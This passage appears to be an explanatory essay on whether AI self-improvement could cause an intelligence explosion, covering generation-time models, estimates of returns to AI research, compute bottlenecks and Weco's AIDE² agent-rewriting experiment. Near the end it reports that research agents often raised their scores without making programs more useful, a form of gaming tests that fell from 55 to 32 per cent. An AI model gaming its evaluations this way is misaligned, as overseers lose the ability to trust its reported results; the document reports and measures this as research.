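A microphone near its own loudspeaker howls because the speaker repeatedly amplifies its own output. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short to notice. Self-improving AI would also advance in steps, but much longer ones, because developers have to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time, a term also used in the study of epidemics and chain reactions.

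Growth that leads to a singularity when it is continuous may not do so when it happens in steps. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A squared per generation. Under the continuous equation, A becomes infinite by the end of the first generation. If the gain arrives only at the end of each generation, A rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is extremely fast, but every value is finite. If every generation takes a month, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. The same holds for finite gains of any size, provided that the generation time never drops below some minimum above zero.

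Ord states the general result as a theorem. When A advances in steps, it reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if both of these are true:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains add up without limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly failing the other. In Ord's first example, the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power A. There is no singularity, because the times add up without limit. In his second, the *n*th generation takes 1 divided by *n* to the power 1.01, which shrinks only slightly faster than in the first example, and adds only 1/*n* to A. This produces a singularity, because the times have a finite sum while A still grows without limit.

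Whether a process has a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If the first generation takes a year and A starts at 1, the example without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. The example with a singularity takes about 100 years to get there, and a day before the singularity A is only about 1,050. Anyone worried about AI would want to know how much A rises in the next few years, and whether the curve has a singularity is almost irrelevant to that.

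### Solomonoff's and Moravec's loops

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described a loop in which each generation takes less time than the last in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, engineers double the speed of computers every two years until AI systems take over the engineering and run on the computers they design. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

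The table compares this with the same loop when no doubling can take less than a month.

| Time since AI took over | Speed, no minimum | Speed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 3 years 10½ months | 32 | 32 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 |
| 6 years | – | About 1 billion |

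With the minimum in place, speed settles into exponential growth by a factor of 4,096 a year, and no singularity occurs. Without the minimum, the eleventh doubling has to take about 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute, and each requires manufacturing new chips. The two columns are identical for nearly the whole four years, so an observer taking measurements in that time could not tell which kind of growth was under way.

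Solomonoff's own model was more careful than the simplified one. He assumed that a fixed yearly budget buys artificial computer scientists, and that the cost of computing halves every four years when the research community is the size of the human one and falls faster as the community grows. If a year's spending would buy as much capacity as all human computer scientists together, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

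He did not believe in the infinity, which he called "a bit high", and wrote that in science such results usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point. He expected the effective scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to presenting mankind with a century's great advances, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and lasers, in a single year.

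Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, made knowledge the quantity that grows. In this model, each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. People working unaided add knowledge at a steady pace, so speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, both knowledge and speed become infinite within a finite time. For example, if unaided people would take three years to make computers 2.7 times as fast, computers that start at the same speed and produce the knowledge themselves would reach infinite speed in three years.

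According to Ord, Moravec later showed that speed need not rise exponentially for the total time to be finite. It is enough for the *n*th generation to be *n* squared times as fast as the first, because the times 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on add up to about 1.6. If it is only *n* times as fast, the times are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their total grows without limit.

All of these models assume either that research stays equally easy or that speed is the only thing that matters. The history of chip-making that Thorstad cites is strong evidence against the first assumption. The second holds only if nothing outside the computer slows the work.

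### What would slow the loop down

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge expected machines more intelligent than people to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He saw no reason why they would not, but Ord gives one. Some loops that could improve AI take seconds, such as changing the software around a model. Training a new model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips takes decades. AI systems can run the short loops very often, but these improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains soon run out if nothing else changes. Ord expects each of the longer loops to have a minimum duration too, but doesn't estimate any.

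Sandberg (2018) reviewed the physical limits and found that computation is still far from its maximum speed, while communication and sensing already operate at theirs. For example, a signal can't cross the Atlantic faster than light. AI research needs a lot of both computation and communication, because training a large model means constantly moving data between thousands of chips. Faster computation would therefore shorten the loop, but not to anywhere near zero.

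Burtsev reached a similar conclusion from a different model. Extra staff and chips can speed up self-amplifying progress only up to a point, after which the length of the development cycle limits its speed. For example, if his recursive reproduction number is 1.25 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can't grow by more than about 56 per cent a year, however much a company spends. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

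Ord sketches how an explosion might go if its generation time has a minimum. At first people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally progress levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling might be the best a silicon chip can do, the best a neural network can do, a lack of data about things nobody writes down, or some weakness in the first system that all its successors inherit. It need not be anywhere near the limits of intelligence, so Ord warns against assuming that the resulting AI would know everything and reason perfectly.

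These results make a literal singularity almost impossible to test in advance. Whether A goes to infinity depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet, and slow growth can be followed by faster growth. If A grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next, 30 in the one after and so on, it would be about 310 times as large after a year but would never become infinite, even though its growth would look like the approach to a singularity. Researchers can rule a singularity in or out only by assuming a particular equation. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times so that others can see whether the loop is getting shorter.

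None of this rules out the kind of claim that Chan and colleagues make, because AI could compress years of progress into months without changing the shape of the curve. In a July interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion (Wiblin, 2026). He thinks much depends on whether AI advances through many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or through rare original ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce.

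### What A measures

Models like Jones's need a number that can double. If a new program does the same work with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled, and engineers can check this on a fixed set of tasks, so most recent models define A as efficiency. Ord points out that they describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because a given stock of chips can run more and more AI workers, who need not become any more intelligent. He regards such a model as a rough lower bound on what might happen, since the AI workers could also build better AI workers. But it doesn't show the succession of ever better designers that Good predicted, and ten thousand times as many mediocre researchers might find very little that the first thousand had missed.

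Intelligence has no agreed measure. Some researchers count how many kinds of task a system can do. Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a program that learns a game from a hundred examples is more intelligent than one that needs a billion to play equally well. People who agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent could still disagree on whether it was twice or ten times as intelligent. The difficulty predates the field, and Zhang and colleagues quote von Neumann's admission that he knew "no adequate name" for the quantity behind his critical threshold.

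Ord shows that researchers who disagree about whether to measure progress on a scale or its logarithm will also disagree about whether progress is faster than exponential, but will agree about whether it has a singularity. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale, as with the Elo ratings of chess programs. But if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date.

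Other changes of scale do matter. The average number of tasks a system completes between failures is about 100 at 99 per cent reliability, about 1,000 at 99.9 per cent, and infinite at 100 per cent. A graph of this number could reach infinity on a particular date, but that would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord compares this with a black hole, whose edge appeared to be a singularity in the first equations for it, published in 1916. Physicists took decades to establish that this was only an effect of the coordinates.

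METR's time horizons have a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean a system could do any task of the kind METR tests, however long, without failing. It could still be slow to learn anything new, or unable to do work that nobody knows how to score. Measures of efficiency also have this weakness. Unlimited computing power helps most where a program can check its own answers, as in mathematics or programming, and might help much less where there is no clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

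Burtsev handles the problem by measuring only how much a system reduces the resources needed to complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, and he says this is not a universal measure of intelligence. This is probably the best available way to test for an explosion, though the tasks go out of date as research advances.

A system could also be highly intelligent and still lack skills that people care about. Ord asked Wiblin to imagine that self-improvement inside a data centre had produced the equivalent of an amazingly bright graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but it wouldn't yet be fit to run Apple, because it would not know the company or have earned anyone's trust. He estimated that it would take from six months to 20 years to be able to do senior jobs, depending on the job. So even a real intelligence explosion might not show up in the economy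 at first.

### A society instead of a mind

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a research team at Google, reject the idea of a single machine that grows ever more intelligent. They argue that intelligence is social, and that it "is high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity". They attribute earlier intelligence explosions to social changes rather than better brains. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing and bureaucracy then let institutions do what no member could, as when a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts for an economy he did not understand.

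They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They also find a small society inside single models. In an earlier study, members of the same group reported that two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, do so partly by generating arguments between different points of view. They prompted the models for more of these arguments and concluded that the arguments were a cause of the models' accuracy. Nobody had trained the models to argue, but the arguing increased when developers rewarded models only for correct answers.

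That finding is testable, and other laboratories can repeat it. The larger claim is much less precise. The article ends by saying that the explosion "is already here", in these internal debates, in people's daily work with AI and in agents that copy themselves and divide up tasks. On this account, the number of interacting minds and the ways they organise themselves are exploding, but the article gives no growth rate or threshold for either. It also predicts that intelligence will become "radically more powerful", which is hard to interpret because intelligence is not a single quantity. If language and writing count as intelligence explosions, an explosion can take thousands of years. That is very different from the sudden acceleration described by Good and by Chan and colleagues, so evidence for one kind of explosion is not evidence for the other.

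The two pictures also conflict less than Evans and colleagues suggest. They say that the idea of a "monolithic singularity" leads governments to guard against a technology that may never exist. But the efficiency models contain many AI researchers rather than a single giant mind. A determines how many can work at once, which Chan and colleagues estimate at 20 million. Many ordinary agents could set off an explosion in this sense if together they did research fast enough.

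Whether it could depends partly on how well the agents work together, which Jones's model represents as the power set at 0.6 in the example above. A lower figure means more duplicated work. Solomonoff thought that in machines it would be well above 1. In a note added to his paper, he said he had probably overestimated how large a machine would have to be to match all computer scientists, because the parts of one machine can share everything they know, while human colleagues have to put it into words. If Evans and colleagues are right that good organisation makes groups much more intelligent than their members, that would also raise the figure and make a fast explosion more likely.

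Researchers could measure this now by giving the same research problems to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one model, organised in different ways, and recording how much more the larger groups get done. Evans and colleagues note that a century of research on human teams has hardly been applied to AI reasoning.

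## Whether returns to AI research are high enough

In Jones's model, fully automated research speeds up only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate r from the history of chips, chess programs and AI models. Their central estimates for software mostly lie between 0.8 and 1.9, so a modest change of method can move an estimate across the threshold.

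### The equation behind r

Most of these researchers use a version of Jones's equation for the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, A:

growth rate of A = k × Rᵈ ÷ Aᵇ

Here R is the amount of research under way and k is a constant. The power d measures duplication (the 0.6 in the earlier example), and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (the 0.5). The returns to research effort, r, are d divided by b.

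When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth exponent is 1 + d − b. The exponent is above 1 exactly when r is, but calculating one from the other requires d. If r is 1.2, for example, the exponent is 1.1 when d is 0.6 and 1.17 when d is 1.

Without duplication, d is 1, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

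| r | Growth exponent | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 4.4 years |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Duplication brings every row closer to the one for r = 1. If d is 0.5 and r is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.79.

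The value of r also doesn't determine how fast the loop starts. At r = 1.5 with no duplication, progress becomes ten times faster after about ten doublings. To fit those doublings into the year and a half that Chan and colleagues mention, the first would have to take about four months.

### Falling productivity in other industries

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, defined as an industry's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. They found that it fell almost everywhere they looked, including farming, medicine and chip-making. Thorstad took his chip-making example from their work.

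Thorstad is right that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more work, but r for chips was still about 5. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Research productivity falls whenever b is above zero, but fully automated research slows down only when b is greater than d. The chip industry is therefore a poor example of returns too low for an explosion.

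The same paper's estimate for the whole American economy implies an r of about 0.3. Part of the gap between 5 and 0.3 comes from what the economists counted. Transistor counts tend to overstate progress, since a chip with a thousand times as many transistors is rarely worth a thousand times as much to its owner. Anyone estimating r for AI has to make a similar choice about what to count.

Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, describes a study by Fort, Schott and Zolas of more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms were getting more ideas per dollar of research, if anything, and could still turn ideas into growth. But one of their measures of ideas was patents, and the number of patents can rise while each one adds less. They also measured research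 effort in dollars, whereas Bloom's group measured it in researchers.

### Estimates for AI software

Chan and colleagues take their central estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field each year, and measured results using existing estimates of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given performance had fallen.

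Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho had used similar methods to estimate r for chess programs in 2024, as had Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision in 2025. The table gives the figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
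| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Ho and Whitfill report 90 per cent intervals, which are narrower than 95 per cent intervals would be, and only the one for language models lies wholly above 1. Chess, the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1, has the best record of results because programs have ratings for every year. For the other fields, researchers have only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. A wide range of pairs of d and b fits such limited data equally well, so the estimates depend partly on the researchers' starting assumptions.

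Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers has weaknesses. A count of papers about language leaves out the work on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision but are used in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Counting papers also doesn't measure how much computing power the researchers had.

They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and its spending on computing power by about 3.7, while software became about three times as efficient each year. These figures make r about 0.96 if computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, and about 1.3 if only staff count. Whether r is above or below the threshold therefore depends on whether computing power counts as research effort.

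OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which this method ignores. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly at universities than at companies, so including universities would raise r. But Ho and Whitfill point out that outside ideas may be less useful at the scale leading companies work at, and then the correction would be small.

They think researchers have got most of what they can from such data and should run experiments instead. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. Other experiments could test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in larger ones, and how much of the progress credited to better software came from better data. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that these experiments would reveal much that machine-learning researchers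 don't already know, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks. But assigning budgets at random would separate the effect of computing power from that of the people who have it. The drawback is that testing whether a result holds at the largest scale requires enough chips for a leading company's training run.

### Whether experiments must grow

In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers can multiply as software improves, but they may have to wait for the chips they need to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill use a standard formula in which computing power contributes two-thirds of research output and labour one-third, so ten times as many researchers with the same computing power produce only about 2.2 times as much research. This cuts the effective r to a third of its original value, from 1.89 to 0.63 and from 1.26 to 0.42.

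The two-thirds figure is rough. In 2024 OpenAI budgeted $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing made up 59 per cent of the total. After adjusting for stock given to staff and other costs, Ho and Whitfill got about 75 per cent, and they chose a figure in between. The estimate for language models is still below 1 at either end of that range.

A defender of the explosion can reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, and there is no reason to cut r. This reply works only if useful experiments stay the same size. A company that uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model may still need as many chips as before to test an idea on that model.

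Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from AI companies to try to answer the question in their title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, labour can replace computing power, for example when researchers design their experiments more carefully. If it is 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so adding researchers doesn't help without adding chips.

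The estimated elasticity depended on what counted as computing power. Counting all research computing gave 2.58 (standard error 0.34), while assuming that experiments must grow along with the largest models gave −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity makes no economic sense here, but the estimate is within the margin of error of 0. Under the first assumption, chips are hardly an obstacle to a software explosion, while under the second, a limited supply of chips prevents one, however high r is. The data didn't show which assumption is right.

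Between these extremes, a shortage of chips would limit an acceleration without preventing it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would still fit two and a half years of advances at the present pace into a month. In the same formula, with equal weights on labour and chips, an elasticity of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of two.

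A company could also escape the limit if AI sped up chipmaking. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), model a network in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive. They derive a condition for faster-than-exponential growth and find that automating research can offset diminishing returns.

Suppose, for example, that r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, and that AI does all the research in both. Each doubling of the AI workforce then leads to 0.7 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.5 of a doubling in computing power. Together these enlarge the workforce by 1.2 doublings, which is enough for acceleration, though neither would be enough alone. An estimate of r below 1 for software is therefore evidence against a software explosion, but not against every kind of intelligence explosion.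 The combined feedback loop would be much slower, though, because it depends on building new chips and factories.

### Many agents working on the same problem

The historical estimates of r are based on data about human researchers, whose numbers at most doubled or tripled in a year. Full automation could add millions of AI researchers at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress within minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on parallel research to the model, so whether and when progress explodes no longer depends on r alone.

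Some early evidence about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, comes from Cunningham and Shetty (2026). In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, they compare an agent to a robot that can pick every apple up to a certain height. They judged in March that agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running the same agent again would not produce another week's worth, because it would already have found the improvements it could reach. In this model, extra copies of a system soon stop helping, and further progress requires a system that can find harder improvements.

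In October, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, based on experiments in which many agents worked in parallel. He found that groups of agents got through large numbers of problems faster but were much less helpful on harder ones, where the gains sometimes seemed to stop altogether. He argues that studies predicting an explosion assume far larger gains. If he is right, d falls as the number of agents rises, and an r estimated from human teams is too high for a workforce of millions.

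Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like, and he studied agents that people organised in today's ways. Dividing the work better could raise d, as Evans and colleagues would expect. But anyone who uses the historical r to predict an explosion assumes that AI researchers duplicate one another's work no more than human researchers do, and these early results give some reason to doubt that.

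### The rising cost of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used spending to study diminishing returns. According to Noah Smith's summary on his blog, Noahpinion, they found that AI progress had sped up, but that each further unit of it cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

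This is evidence that b is above zero. Nearly everyone who uses these models already accepts this, including people who think an explosion is possible. To show that r is below 1, Garicano and Imas would need to show that b is greater than d. A rising cost per unit isn't enough, since the research cost of each doubling in chips rose even though r was about 5. Their finding does count against Bostrom's supposition that improvement becomes easier as AI gets better.

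In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published a month before his article on agents, Naam calculated that the whole self-improvement loop would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues compared a 9 per cent gain with a 15 per cent threshold, a gap of less than a factor of two. The two calculations use different models, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the researchers agree that the loop is below its threshold and disagree widely about how far. Naam says that forecasters have often underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that better data is needed.

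### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects to how Jones's equation adds researchers together. The equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible and replaces the single quantity A with two quantities that depend on it.

He divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, with people doing the rest, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on its tasks per unit of computing power. Research needs every kind of task, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. He assumes that the number of staff and the stock of chips stay fixed, and defines an explosion as progress that keeps accelerating anyway.

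Neither kind of improvement is enough without the other:

- **If only efficiency improves,** AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but waits for people to finish theirs.
- **If only capability improves,** AI takes over more tasks but has no more computing power to do them with, so each task gets a thinner share.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of r, both of which have to be above 1. The lower one determines how progress behaves in the long run. In his model, people always keep some of the tasks, though their share shrinks towards zero. If it shrinks fast enough, an explosion can occur without research being fully automated.

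For this condition, Tadepalli compares how often efficiency doubles with how often research staff do. Staff at leading AI companies have doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. He combines four estimates of efficiency, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running AI models and a sixth to each of the others, and finds that efficiency doubles about every 9 months. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of staff, which puts the returns at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

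The next table shows what the returns would be if he had relied on any one of the four.

| Estimate of efficiency | Efficiency doubles about every | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 7 months | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 8.4 months | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 9 months | 1.07 |
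| Training improvements that don't depend on scale | 8 years | 0.10 |

The last row comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, made up of a factor of about 2,700 from innovations whose benefit depended on the scale of training and a factor of only 2.6 from the rest. It is hard to know how much weight to give this estimate. If AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding scale-dependent improvements, it is much too low. If those improvements helped mainly because companies kept buying more chips, the other three estimates are too high.

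**Capability.** Nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates this indirectly:

1. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46 per cent of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power for training. Only the software part counts, because chips are fixed in the model.
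3. In METR's set of test tasks, much of the total working time belongs to a small number of long tasks. From that pattern, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do.
4. He assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, which determines how much the remaining human work holds everything else back.

These steps give capability returns of 3.45, which is above 1, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The third step is weak. Tadepalli estimated the pattern from 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and only 15 of them took longer than four hours. When he included all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automated about 30 per cent of the remaining work, which would lower the returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which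 much real research lacks. Tadepalli says that nobody has estimated the elasticity in the fourth step.

To see how the uncertainties combine, he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input. Returns were high enough for both capability and efficiency in 49 per cent of them, for capability alone in 37 per cent, for efficiency alone in 7 per cent, and for neither in 7 per cent. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle.

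The 49 per cent is the share of cases in which the model produces an intelligence explosion, given ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of one happening. The model also counts any lasting acceleration as an explosion, so some of those cases are slow. At an r of 1.07 with no duplication, ten doublings would take 8.2 years if the first took one year, compared with ten years at an r of exactly 1. Compressing years of progress into months would take a considerably higher r or a much faster start.

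Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. Explosions happened in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments, the obstacle Whitfill and Wu studied. If those chips count as research effort, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to about 0.8. The model also leaves out a way an explosion could start more easily. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, whereas some forecasters expect such judgement to drive the whole acceleration.

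### Whether the estimates test the claim

The claim that fully automated AI research has an r above 1 is testable, because a careful measurement could show that it is false. But the estimates so far have not tested it, since they would look much the same whether the true r were 0.8 or 1.4. Fermi's measurements were precise enough to show that his first uranium pile fell short of its threshold, whereas the interval for AI research runs from 0.45 to 2.52 and so includes values on both sides of 1. Critics who say diminishing returns make an explosion impossible therefore go beyond the evidence, and so does anyone who treats the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 as proof that one would happen.

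More data of the same kind would not settle the question unless researchers also agreed on what to measure. Switching between published efficiency measures is enough to move Tadepalli's estimate from 0.10 to 1.36, and counting chips as research effort lowers it further. Before anyone collects next year's figures, the two sides would have to choose a fixed set of tasks, decide whether to count chips, and say how far below 1 an estimate must fall to be evidence against an explosion. If the true value is close to 1, even a measurement accurate to within 10 per cent wouldn't settle it, though in that case any acceleration would be slow at first.

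Even a precise estimate of r would describe only the past, because r could later fall, as Burtsev's reproduction number can. An r of 1.5 in 2026 would be good evidence that a loop could start, but weaker evidence about how far it would go. Researchers would need to measure r again with each new generation of systems. A fall towards 1, which they could detect while the loop was still running, would be evidence against a long explosion.

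Smith concludes that only time will tell whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. AI companies could provide much of the answer sooner. Outsiders estimate efficiency largely from the prices of openly available models, which also reflect profit margins and cheaper hardware. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Companies know how much computing power their own models use for each task. They also have the spending figures that Chan and colleagues want reported, and they know how often results from small experiments fail on large models, which Whitfill and Wu had to make an assumption about.

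Some companies have started to publish figures, but outsiders can't yet use them for these calculations. METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic relies on data that isn't public, so Smith found that judging it required a lot of guesswork. Anthropic has also divided its own research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI has automated it, but it published only the totals. The ratings for each category are almost exactly what Tadepalli needed in place of METR's test tasks. With them, he could have measured how quickly the human share of the work is shrinking instead of inferring it from 15 long tasks.

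## What laboratory records and experiments show about AI speeding up AI research

The estimates of r concern research that AI does without people. In 2026, AI systems were already doing part of the research at the companies that build them, so researchers could look for a speed-up directly in controlled experiments and company records.

### An agent that rewrites an agent

In September, Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, published one such experiment, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent receives a working program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a small AI model. It edits the program repeatedly until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one version. In the outer loop, another agent edits the first agent's code, for example by changing how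 that agent decides what to try next.

The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works. The system then grades it on data it has not seen, averaging over tasks in machine learning, optimisation puzzles and the design of other agents. A rewritten agent replaces the current one only if its grade is higher. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade means that the agent spends it better.

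AIDE² rewrote only the harness, the ordinary code around a model that manages its search, memory and checks. The language models stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 powering the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash the inner one.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven beat the best grade so far, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

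Some of that rise may be luck, because picking the best of a hundred noisy results tends to favor lucky ones. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. On one of them, a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks, the improved agents found nearly the same solution on all three attempts, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once. But an agent from the middle of the run beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

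The agents also cheated less as the run went on, even though the grade did not reward honesty. On a separate set of programming tasks, Srikanth and colleagues counted how often an agent raised its score without making the program more useful. That rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent.

The accepted rewrites solved problems that human engineers also work on. The original agent always developed its best attempt so far, so it could get stuck on one idea. The final agent chooses among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best attempt. It also reads short summaries instead of rereading its whole history as the original did, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and let it make more attempts. At least one change, a new rule for avoiding lucky scores, never affected which attempt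 the agent submitted. The savings are useful, but a fifty-fold cut to the same prompts can't be repeated.

The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two were among the first six proposals and only five among the other 93. This fits the idea that improvements get harder to find, though seven accepted rewrites are too few to establish a trend.

### The ignition test

The human-built agent did all the rewriting during those eight days and never used any of the improvements it found, though Weco calls the run recursive self-improvement. The run shows that an AI agent can improve another agent's code without help, but not that each improvement makes the next one easier. It belongs in the middle level of the scale that Zhang and colleagues borrowed from Yampolskiy.

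Srikanth and colleagues used what they call the ignition test to check whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. They gave the best agent from the first half of the run the outer agent's job, so that it rewrote a copy of itself. In the comparison runs, the human-built agent rewrote the same starting agent. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. If the improved agent was better at the job, its runs should have ended with higher grades or reached them sooner.

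The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent's runs reached their final level after roughly 20 steps, versus roughly 40 for the human-built agent's. But runs with the same agent varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They claim only that the improved agent was not obviously worse at the job.

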